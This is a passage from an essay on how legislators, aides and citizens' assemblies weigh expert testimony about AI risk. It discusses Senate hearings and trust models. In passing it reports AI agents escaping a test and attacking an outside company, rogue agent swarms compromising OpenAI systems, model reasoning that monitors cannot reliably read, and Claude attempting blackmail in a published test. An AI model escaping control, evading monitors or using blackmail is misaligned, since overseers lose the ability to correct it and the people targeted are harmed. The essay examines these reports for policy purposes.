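Five weak tests would then be noticeably better than one. But if she applies every test by consulting the same trusted newspaper, the tests will probably all be right or all be wrong, and five are no better than one. If she trusts the wrong sources, each test may be less accurate than a coin toss.

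| Chance that each test is right | Five independent tests | Five tests that all rest on one source |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |

Levy's objection is, in effect, that a layperson cannot tell which row she is in. That is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't make the tests useless. Levy defines trespassing as reaching a conclusion on a question outside one's competence. A council member who moves from 50% to 60% confidence in a witness has not reached a conclusion, and that small change may be enough to decide a close vote.

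His claim that people would already have used any helpful check is also more plausible for climate change than for AI. People have argued about climate change for decades, but new evidence about AI arrives every month, and many legislators are considering AI risk for the first time.

Laypeople also differ in the mistakes they make. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's tests with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people judge messages. They find close parallels, since people already consider a speaker's past performance, what the majority thinks and whether the speaker has a reason to take care. But people also make systematic mistakes. Some cannot follow the reasoning, while others misjudge the source, often because of political hostility. Telling the second group to check sources more diligently may help little if hostility shapes what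 they find.

Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Levy that ordinary citizens can use these tests. A critic of Anderson doubts that a high-school education teaches anyone to detect invented data or find the right reviews of a scientific literature. In a new emergency, there may also be no Wikipedia article like the one that helped Anderson with global warming. A layperson looking for a consensus has to decide how many experts must agree and which experts to count. The critic suggests that experts should share this work by making it easier for the public to assess them. An AI researcher could, for example, state which of her claims other specialists dispute.

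### Formal models of choosing whom to trust

Some philosophers have used computer simulations to find out what happens when people rely on whoever has been most accurate. Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, gives her simulated scientists an advantage that no real layperson has: everyone can see everyone else's complete and correctly marked record. The scientists are trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, then combines her own evidence with the average opinion of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best:

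new belief = c × belief from her own evidence + (1 − c) × average belief of her chosen colleagues

Here c is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to her own evidence. The scientists also differ in how accurately they reason and how many colleagues they consult.

Across 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the scientists' beliefs were less accurate on average when they consulted the best performers than when they worked alone. The most widely consulted scientists were also much less reliably the most accurate. Early records depend heavily on luck, so the group began by following scientists who had been lucky, and everyone's opinions moved towards theirs. Once the opinions were nearly the same, track records could no longer show who was better.

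In Huang's model, the group became considerably more accurate when scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone. Having half of them choose colleagues at random helped only a little. These scientists also collect evidence themselves, so her result does not show how complete novices would do. But it suggests that laypeople shouldn't assume the experts most admired by other experts are the most accurate.

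Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, reach a more optimistic result using real people's answers. They took 376 Americans' judgements on 1,200 general-knowledge statements, half of them true, and used them to simulate each person as an agent. In each round, an agent picks a statement, consults another agent at random and then learns whether the statement is true. If the other agent's answer was better, the first becomes slightly more likely to consult that agent again.

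After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between how often agents were right and how often others consulted them was about 0.81. The agents found the best performers without having to reason about expertise, and they did so faster when they pooled their experiences into a shared reputation.

The two simulations differ in ways that matter for AI risk. Douven and Kriegeskorte's agents learn the truth about every statement they ask about, and they never change their answers, so a lucky agent's mistakes can't spread. In Huang's simulation, the experts absorb one another's opinions, and nobody learns the coin's true bias, only how each toss came out. People who forecast an AI takeover are more like Huang's experts. They read one another's work and see individual events without learning the long-run risk. They also have few resolved predictions, so a forecaster who became famous for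 one early success may deserve less of a following than she has.

### An aide with two days

Suppose a legislative aide has two days to write a brief on whether advanced AI could escape human control. She can learn something from each of Goldman's tests, but each time she also has to take something on trust.

| Test | What she can find out | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Which objections each side has tried to answer | Specialists' opinions of the answers |
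| Agreement | That the median researcher in a large survey put extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or 10% | That the people who replied were typical and had some basis for their answers |
| Credentials | That winners of the highest award in computing disagree | That the award is relevant to this question |
| Interests | Who would gain from a warning or a denial | Her own guess at how far this affects what they say |
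| Track record | That experts and superforecasters both underestimated recent progress in AI | That short-range accuracy tells her something about the long range |

By the end of the second day, she can tell her employer that AI agents have escaped from a test and attacked an outside company, and that both companies have confirmed it. She can say that some well-qualified people think a permanent loss of control is likely, while others think it is nearly impossible. She can also reject both the claim that no serious researcher is worried and the claim that researchers agree a catastrophe is coming.

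A second aide, equally careful, might believe that AI companies, safety organisations and the people who survey them are all one group that profits from alarm. He would discount the survey, treat the companies' confirmation as advertising and consult critics of the industry. Levy would say that both aides used the tests properly and that the tests can't show whose starting beliefs were right, and he seems to be correct. Goldman's tests can still bring people closer to agreement if they already trust some of the same sources, as two aides in one legislature probably do. For example, if both accept Hugging Face's account of its own break-in, they can agree that it happened.

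Neither aide can use the tests to tell whether the chance of losing control is nearer 1% or 30%. The first aide should give the range, say what would have to be true for each end to be right, and check whether the difference affects the vote. It doesn't if the measure is cheap enough to be worth its cost even at 1%. If the measure is expensive, two days of reading isn't enough and she needs more help, perhaps from a body that assesses such evidence for the public.

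### Asking a chatbot

A busy aide may put the question to an AI chatbot. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, observes that people are starting to treat language models as expert authorities. He also says that journalists depend on people whose knowledge they cannot fully understand. A journalist who uses a chatbot to decide which of those people to believe has to trust the chatbot as well.

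Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of a technology whose success outsiders can easily observe, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But a chatbot can also be wrong in fluent, sensible prose, and a layperson may not notice. The OpenAI model that METR used to read the records of the Hugging Face attack also made mistakes, but METR's staff could catch some of them because they knew the subject and had the records. An aide who asks a chatbot to summarize the AI-risk debate usually has neither advantage.

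Goldman designed his tests for people, and most of them work less well on chatbots:

- **Arguments.** A chatbot can produce a rebuttal to almost any objection, and can usually argue the opposite case just as smoothly if asked. Having an answer to everything is therefore very weak evidence of being right. Its plain language may also make readers overconfident, as easy articles did in the experiments on the easiness effect, though those experiments did not test chatbots.
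- **Agreement.** Asking one chatbot the same question ten times is like checking a headline by buying more copies of the newspaper, an example that Nguyen borrows from Wittgenstein. Different companies' chatbots are not fully independent either, because the companies train them on much of the same writing.
- **Credentials.** High scores in mathematics or programming show real ability, but no examination tests whether a chatbot can estimate the probability of an AI takeover.
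- **Interests.** The company that trained the chatbot has a stake in what the public believes about AI. An aide can compare answers from companies that take different positions, but she can't see how training shaped them.
- **Track record.** This test works best, because she can ask questions whose answers she already knows or can look up. Success on those questions is a reason to trust the chatbot with similar ones, such as what a bill says, and a much weaker reason to trust its opinion on extinction.

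A chatbot can also make it easier to build a personal echo chamber. If the aide dislikes an answer, she can reword the question until she gets one that seems more reasonable, and she may not realise that she has been picking the answer she prefers. She will do better to ask the chatbot for material she can check, such as the best published objections to a witness's claim. She can then read the originals and put the objections to the witness.

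## What legislators learn from expert hearings

A hearing lets a legislator put an objection to an expert in person, and ask again if the answer misses the point. In the US Congress, a committee's chair picks the subject and the chair's staff choose most of the witnesses, although the minority party can usually name at least one. Staff talk to the witnesses beforehand and write a memo with suggested questions. The witnesses send in written testimony, summarise it in about five minutes each, and then take questions from one member at a time. A member usually has five to seven minutes, including the witnesses' answers. A member who uses two of those minutes giving an opinion may have time for only two or three questions, but can send more in writing afterwards.

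Many witnesses testify under oath, and a witness who then knowingly says something false about an important matter commits perjury. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath, so the oath adds less than it seems to. The oath doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it hardly affects forecasts, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness didn't believe the forecast.

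The threat of punishment for lying improves the reliability of testimony most when witnesses describe what they did or saw. Gioino reported that Alex Turner told the New York council about his attempt to change a deal between Google and the Pentagon. Turner said he had sent 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, but according to Turner, Google signed before they had finished evaluating them. A council member could not confirm this during the hearing, but she knew whom to ask next because Turner had named the people involved.

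### Who chooses the witnesses

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) compiles records of 74,082 congressional committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. It finds that different kinds of witnesses provide different amounts of analytical information, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. The choice of witnesses can therefore limit what a legislator learns by questioning them.

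Two Senate hearings in 2026 gave nearly opposite pictures of AI. In March, industry witnesses at a Commerce Committee subcommittee hearing called "Less Hype, More Help" presented AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. On 30 September, witnesses at a different subcommittee's hearing, "Rogue AI", mostly agreed that the most advanced systems will outgrow their developers' ability to control them, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

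Agreement among witnesses is weak evidence of agreement among experts if committee staff chose the witnesses for their opinions. Suppose 40% of AI researchers think a loss of control is likely. If staff picked five researchers at random, all five would hold that view only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so a unanimous panel would suggest that the true share is higher. But staff who look for researchers with that view can find five whether the true share is 40% or 4%.

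The same problem affected a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026 with two American and two Chinese experts. According to Pekingnology, the panel was asked whether people like Geoffrey Hinton are exaggerating when they give a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that all four said such warnings were not overstated. At least one of them, Max Tegmark, was already a well-known campaigner on AI risk. The audience could learn why these four were worried, but not whether most experts share their concern.

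### The Senate hearing on "rogue" AI

Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the September hearing, which lasted about two hours. The five witnesses who took the oath were Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the law professor Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, and Daniel Kokotajlo. *Rogue AI* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026) gives the date and the witnesses' affiliations.

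The senators' reported questions and concerns can be sorted by what kind of answer they called for.

| Kind | What senators raised | Who could have checked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Andy Kim worried that companies never report many incidents with AI agents | The companies, but none testified |
| Mechanism | Ruben Gallego's exchange with Hobbhahn turned to how anyone could monitor reasoning that people can't read | Other AI researchers, in part |
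| Forecast | Gallego asked how far off such unreadable reasoning was | Researchers with access to the systems |
| Liability | Hawley asked why companies shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause | Lawyers, on what the law says now |
| Geopolitics | Joni Ernst and Gary Peters feared losing ground to China, and Gallego doubted the assumption behind this | Specialists on China, but none testified |

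A person with no technical training could have raised every point in the table. The senators' difficulty was in judging the answers.

**Liability.** Hawley, who according to LaCasse is unsure whether AI will lead to human extinction, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill doesn't go quite that far. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. If an AI agent crashed a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to prove recklessness, and much of the evidence would be in the company's files. Under the strict liability that Ohm recommended for serious injuries, a victim would not have to prove fault. Senators can see this difference without any knowledge of AI, and it could decide whether victims are paid.

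Ohm could tell legislators what existing law covers, such as negligence, defective products and unfair business practices. He also suggested letting people sue AI developers under the main federal law against hacking. Lawyers may disagree with him about how courts would apply these laws, but they can check his account against statutes and past cases, which anyone can read.

**Unreadable reasoning.** Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it to find out what a system is trying to do. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far we are from systems that communicate in a form people can no longer clearly interpret. According to Liu, he answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that it had already happened. The year before, researchers had been unable to fully understand an OpenAI model's reasoning, which was partly not in English. Hobbhahn said researchers have no reliable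 way to monitor such systems. They could train other models to translate the reasoning, but he called that "very brittle".

This was a good question because Gallego asked for a length of time and got an answer that anyone could understand. The answer also turned a forecast into a claim about the past, which is easier to check. But the explanation that followed made a weaker claim than "minus 12 months" suggested. Reasoning that people cannot *fully* understand may still be mostly readable, and a listener might have thought that researchers can no longer read it at all. A senator could have asked how much of the reasoning was unreadable and whether this had made dangerous behaviour harder to detect. A senator could also have asked whether OpenAI agreed, though only that question would have needed someone from OpenAI in the room.

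**Facts about incidents.** Kim worried about incidents that nobody outside the companies knows about, and Kokotajlo's statement gave him some grounds for this. Kokotajlo said there had been several rogue swarms (groups of agents working together without permission), at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. He said METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

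The six days and the single incident are more useful to a senator than the vivid comparison, because Painter was at the same table and could have corrected either detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter called for companies to disclose more about their systems' abilities and about incidents.

Gallego doubted that Beijing would let AI agents operate unchecked. This exposed an assumption that others had treated as obvious, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. China could keep agents away from its public and still develop them as fast as possible in laboratories. The two Chinese experts on Sanders's panel in April would have been better to ask than any of the five witnesses, though they could not speak for their government.

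### Who was absent

Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it received the invitation on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The short notice may explain Altman's absence, but private meetings don't replace public testimony, because a company can make its case in them without a critic present to contradict it. AI executives had also met privately with President Trump and the Speaker of the House the day before the hearing.

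No one from another AI developer or from Hugging Face testified either, and neither did any researcher known for doubting the danger. The published accounts mention no witness who disputed it. Gaudette came closest to expressing caution when he said that AI is not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems, but is making attacks faster and easier for less skilled people. In his example, an AI system helped someone attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default login details. A senator who is unsure about superintelligence can still learn from this example that changing default passwords is a simple precaution.

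Without an opponent on the panel, some claims went unexamined. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), published the same day, states that Claude made the code for training a small model 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A reader can confirm that this is roughly a 17-fold improvement, but cannot confirm that the test resembles ordinary research. The paper also repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. A sceptic would probably have asked what "leads" means and who decided when a project counts. A senator could ask these questions too, but she is less likely to think of them during her five minutes.

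### The 2023 hearing with Sam Altman and Gary Marcus

In May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. HYGO News' *3 Hypotheses From Kennedy* reports that Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from regulating it in a harmful way. He then asked what rules the witnesses would make. Altman suggested a government agency that would license the most powerful systems. Kennedy's approach was sensible for a layperson, because he admitted what he did not know and made the experts commit to specific proposals.

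Senator Richard Blumenthal handled one question less well. He read out an old statement by Altman that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Marcus later pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, and added that he did not think it was unemployment. Altman then said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

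Altman's second answer was still vague, but the senators had learned that his first had avoided the question. They learned this because the hearing included a rival expert who knew Altman's views and had no reason to protect him. Blumenthal had also made the question easy to evade by offering a less alarming subject. He would have done better to read out the statement, ask whether Altman still believed it, and stop.

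Two months later the same subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who all took catastrophic risk seriously. The official record (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023) lists five senators as present. Most senators could therefore learn from that hearing only by reading the transcript or relying on staff.

### What private meetings add

According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough. He held nine AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, reported that he invited all 100 senators to the first forum but closed it to the public. Nearly two dozen executives, campaigners and union leaders each had three minutes to speak on a subject of their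 choice.

Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the senators were sitting there without asking questions (Fortune, 2023). If so, they gave up the main advantage of a meeting over written statements.

In remarks published by Senate Democrats, Schumer said that every participant raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The question was too vague to reveal a consensus. According to a person in the room, IBM's chief executive opposed the licensing that other companies favoured, and both positions give government a role. Participants could also see how others were voting, which may have influenced their answers.

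The eighth forum, in December 2023, was about AI's risks. The participant list published by Senator Schumer's office includes Bengio and Russell, who had warned of catastrophe, and sceptics such as Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom). The answers were "all over the place", and some participants declined to answer. Schumer also said that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected.

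Participants at the forum gave Schumer widely differing probabilities, which showed him a disagreement he could not have seen at the September 2026 hearing, where nobody argued the other side. The public could read the participants' prepared statements but not their probabilities. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* lists what he thought everyone could agree on, starting with the point that AI offers great benefits if managed properly and poses immediate and long-term risks if not. A senator who had missed the forum would have learned more from the probabilities than from this list.

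The private briefing that Sanders arranged for September 2026 was smaller, with only Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra due to speak. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that the subject would be the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, and Stan noted that nobody from an AI company was on the list. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) described Tegmark's impressions of Washington after the briefing, so it did take place.

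In a private briefing, a senator can admit that she doesn't understand a basic term without worrying that an opponent will use a clip of it in an advertisement. She can also ask a speaker how confident he really is. But only the people in the room can notice if a speaker exaggerates, and at this briefing all the announced speakers were on the same side of the argument. Journalists also cannot compare what the speakers said there with what they say later.

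### Stories and expert information

Legislators who hear expert evidence may still pay more attention to a personal story. In September 2025 Senator Hawley held a hearing on chatbots and children, where parents, psychologists and AI safety experts testified. His office's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025) puts the parents' testimony first, including a mother's account that her son had changed within months of downloading a chatbot app.

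*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports a field experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI policy think tank to email 7,355 US state legislators about AI. Some legislators received a story, others received expert information, and a control group received neither. The researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on links. Stories and expert information each raised engagement by at least 30% compared with the control email, and the two were about equally effective.

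A 30% rise may be small in absolute terms. If 10 in every 100 offices would have clicked on a link in the control email, a 30% increase would add only 3 more. Staff open many legislators' emails, so the experiment partly measured what interests aides. A click shows curiosity but doesn't measure whether the reader understood anything or changed their mind. The result still counts against the idea that legislators ignore technical information unless a story comes with it.

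The result suggests that a chair who wants senators to pay attention need not choose between a grieving parent and a scientist. But their testimony is evidence for different things. The mother could say what happened to her son, but not how often chatbots harm children or whether the app caused the change. An expert with good data might be able to answer those questions. A senator who hears both should not treat sympathy for the mother as evidence of how common the harm is.

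Legislators often say that they know too little about AI. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Many felt underprepared and not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, though a majority supported government oversight. People do not always judge their own knowledge accurately, and the second survey took place three years before the 2026 hearings.

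### Better and worse questions

A lay question is useful if a general statement can't answer it and the legislator can act on the answer. At a June 2025 House committee hearing on AI and competition with China, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army (U.S. Congress, 2025). The clip may have got his colleagues' attention, but it isn't evidence of what AI will do.

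*Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, reports that at the same hearing the Republican Neal Dunn asked about a published Anthropic test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Dunn did not need to understand how Claude works to ask about a published result, and one of the witnesses, Anthropic's head of policy Jack Clark, could explain it.

Most of the questions above could have been improved with a follow-up.

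| Question | Strength or weakness | Possible follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Does government need a role in regulating AI? | People with opposite plans can all say yes | Which rule would you accept that would have delayed your latest release? |
| What is your p(doom)? | Shows how widely experts differ, but "doom" can mean several things | By what year, and what evidence would halve your number? |
| Is Hinton exaggerating? | Weak when everyone on the panel shares his worry | Who is the best-informed person who thinks so, and where do you think they go wrong? |
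| How far off is unreadable reasoning? | Gets a short answer in plain words | How much of it was unreadable, and has OpenAI confirmed this? |
| Why did your model try to blackmail someone in a test? | Starts from a published result | How often did it happen, and what had you told the model to do? |

Staff can prepare all of these follow-ups before a hearing. They can also ask an outside specialist what a good answer would contain, so that the senator recognises a poor one. She is less likely to catch a wrong number, which is a reason to ask for sources in writing.

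### Whether hearings are theatre

Members often seem to have made up their minds before a hearing starts. Hawley announced his liability bill on a Tuesday and held the hearing the next day. Blumenthal used some of his time to promote another bill, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life, a claim that none of the five witnesses could help him assess.

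The legislative results have been poor too. In 2023 Schumer wanted to pass a bipartisan law within about a year. Three years later, on the eve of the "Rogue AI" hearing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations* (Gioino, 2026) makes a similar complaint in its title.

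However, failed bills are weak evidence that senators learned nothing, because two senators can fully understand the same testimony and still disagree about China or about how much risk to accept. To find out whether they learned anything, somebody would have to ask them the same factual questions before and after the hearing, as Kestin and Soares did with their audience at Harvard. Hawley drafted his bill early, but the hearing may still have been useful to him, since Ohm gave him a reason to consider strict liability instead of a recklessness test.

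Hearings also produce a public record, which is useful even if every senator present has already decided. At the New York hearing, none of the four companies could say how large the risk was. If one of them later tells a legislature that the risk is negligible, a journalist can ask what it has learned since.

Legislators can already compare Altman's testimony from two Senate hearings. In May 2023 he proposed licensing the most powerful AI systems. Two years later he called it "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release, according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He may have had different rules in mind, since licensing a few very powerful systems would affect far fewer companies than making every developer vet theirs. Or he may have changed his mind, or found that licensing no longer suited OpenAI. A layperson can't tell which from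 the two statements alone, but can see that they need explaining. A senator could have asked Altman to explain them if he had come to the September 2026 hearing.

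## What citizens' assemblies do with expert advice

Members of a citizens' assembly have no special training, but they get far more time with experts than a senator does at a hearing. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. They also had no party to answer to or bill to promote. But assembly members seldom choose the question or most of the experts.

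### How an assembly works

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into what happens before, during and after the meetings. The details vary, but most assemblies go through these steps:

1. A government or another organiser sets the question, the budget and the timetable.
2. It invites a large number of people at random. From those who accept, it draws a group that resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on.
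3. Members receive briefing materials that explain the subject and the main options.
4. They hear specialists and campaigners, and question them.
5. They talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure that a few people don't do all the talking.
6. The groups draft recommendations and the whole assembly votes on them. In Snohomish County, members approved 35 of more than 50.

Expert influence on a citizens' assembly starts before any witness speaks. Whoever writes the briefing decides which disputes to mention, and members are unlikely to ask about an objection they have never heard. Experts may also be involved at the end, when members' proposals are assessed. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, describes an assembly of about 65 Brussels residents on digital technology. FARI, a university institute for AI, belongs to the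 group of experts that oversees the assembly's content and procedure, and its staff will advise members and help analyse their proposals. An expert who tells members that a proposal won't work can affect the result as much as a witness can, but less visibly.

The lottery has limits too. People who give up several weekends to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than those who decline. Organisers can correct for age or region, but they can correct for attitudes to AI only if they ask about them. Small groups can also miss minority opinions. If 10% of the population holds some view, a random group of 11 people has a 31% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). For a group of 60, the chance is about 0.2%.

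### How assemblies differ from polls and consultations

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, also brings together a random sample of people to hear evidence and discuss it. Participants answer the same questions before and after, and the researchers mainly report how their opinions changed, so participants don't have to agree on a recommendation. An open consultation takes comments from anyone who wants to contribute.

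| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll | Open online consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A few dozen to about 150 people, chosen by lot | Usually several hundred people, chosen at random | Anyone who signs up |
| Contact with experts | Days of briefings and questions | A briefing and question sessions, often over a weekend | Often only some background reading |
| Result | Recommendations | Opinions before and after | Comments and survey answers |
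| Main weakness as evidence | The group is small | Answers depend on the questions and briefing | People with strong views are likelier to take part |

A legislator can learn less about the public from a consultation than from an assembly, even if the consultation has many more participants. If people who fear losing their jobs to AI are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they will be over-represented whether 3,000 people respond or 3 million.

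### What people have recommended on AI

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, ran a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that 60 of the 16,000 people the organisers had invited took part. They met over three weekends from February to April, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*. The ministry chose the subject because AI was, in its words, "an extremely hot topic".

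The panel produced nine key messages. The first one listed in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) is that AI should assist workers, not replace them. Press Club Brussels Europe reports that members were also concerned about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, which they thought EU policy did not cover well enough. The panel had little chance of changing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024 and the panel did not present its messages until 25 May.

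The 11-member People's Panel on AI met in England in November 2023, at the same time as the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, the Sortition Foundation, which runs such lotteries, balanced the members by age, gender, ethnicity, where they lived and how familiar they were with AI. Over four days they spoke with experts, tried AI tools, watched the summit's livestream and went to the AI Fringe, a separate series of events. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens.

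Connected by Data, the group that organised the panel, campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI. It asked members, as one of their tasks, to imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI, so it isn't surprising that they recommended a body with citizens on it. They may have reached the same conclusion without prompting, but a legislator can't tell from the recommendation alone.

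In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, published the proposals of a four-day assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland. It had surveyed people in the region beforehand about their views on AI. The centre researches AI and aims to educate the public about it. Like many technical bodies that might run such an assembly, it knows the subject well but has its own views on what the public ought to know.

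Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked with Meta on deliberative polls. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, which the lab helped run, drew nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Meta then held two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users, how they should treat cultural differences and how long companies should keep data. These are reasonable questions for the public, but they concern how to run a product that Meta had already decided to build.

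### Engaged California

California opened a larger exercise to all its residents on 7 May 2026. The state first ran a questionnaire, which closed on 2 July, and then held small group discussions, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part in one or both.

California's programme on AI is closer to an open consultation with discussions added than to a citizens' assembly, though the state calls it deliberative democracy. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* invited every Californian to join in, and the organisers drew the second phase's discussion groups from people who had already signed up. They meant the groups to reflect the state's workforce. Choosing participants this way can balance the number of nurses and programmers, but it can't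 bring in nurses who never heard of the programme or had no interest in it.

The state published its report in October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that participants backed most. They wanted AI companies to answer for the damage their products do, limits on what AI's appetite for resources costs communities and nature, and rules on where and how people may use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release.

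Government Technology reports that a language model helped staff find themes in the comments and sort them for the report. If the model overlooked a rare concern, a reader of the report could not tell. Staff could check by having people sort a random sample of the comments and comparing the results.

Engaged California has a possible conflict of interest. Gardels mentions in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that Tino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, was a key figure in designing it. There is no sign that this helped AI companies, since the participants' priorities included holding them accountable. It is less clear what the state will do with those priorities. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract plenty of participation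 without giving people real influence, unless institutions commit to acting on the results. California has made only a weak commitment, saying that the recommendations will help guide its policy.

### Whether participants judged the size of the risk

Belgium wanted a vision for AI in the EU, Snohomish County wanted advice on its own use of AI, and California asked about work. The participants mainly said what rules and aims they wanted. None of these organisers asked them to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

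The English panel came closest to the subject of catastrophic risk, because it followed a summit about the safety of the most advanced AI. But the AI Fringe aimed to broaden the conversation beyond that, and the panel's tasks did not include judging how dangerous such systems are. A global governing body could deal with extinction, deepfakes or both, so members could support such a body without agreeing on the danger. California's support for making companies liable is likewise not evidence that Californians expect AI to escape human control.

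Some people think that assemblies should leave judgments about the size of the risk to specialists. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are good at setting norms and at reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately, but not at diagnosing technical incidents. If an AI system attacked a hospital, for example, officials would have no time to convene an assembly, but one that had met the year before could already have decided when officials may order a company to shut a system down.

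People who fear a catastrophe have reason to be less satisfied. The post *World Citizen Assembly about AI* announces plans for a global assembly, but its writer doubts that AI safety would come up in most countries unless organisers raised it. The writer imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s concluding that air pollution was important and climate change was a long-term problem. Politicians might then have cited that conclusion for years as a reason to wait.

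If the organisers of a citizens' assembly leave extinction off the agenda, members may never hear of it, but if they include it, critics can say that they steered members towards it. Either choice influences the result, so organisers should at least publish their reasons.

Climate assemblies offer limited guidance on assessing AI risk, because much of the argument about the danger of climate change was settled before they began. Britain had legally committed to net-zero emissions by 2050 before Climate Assembly UK met in 2020, and the assembly's 108 members considered how to reach that target. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Neither group had to decide whether climate scientists were right, whereas members of an assembly on AI catastrophe would hear experts who still disagree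 about the danger.

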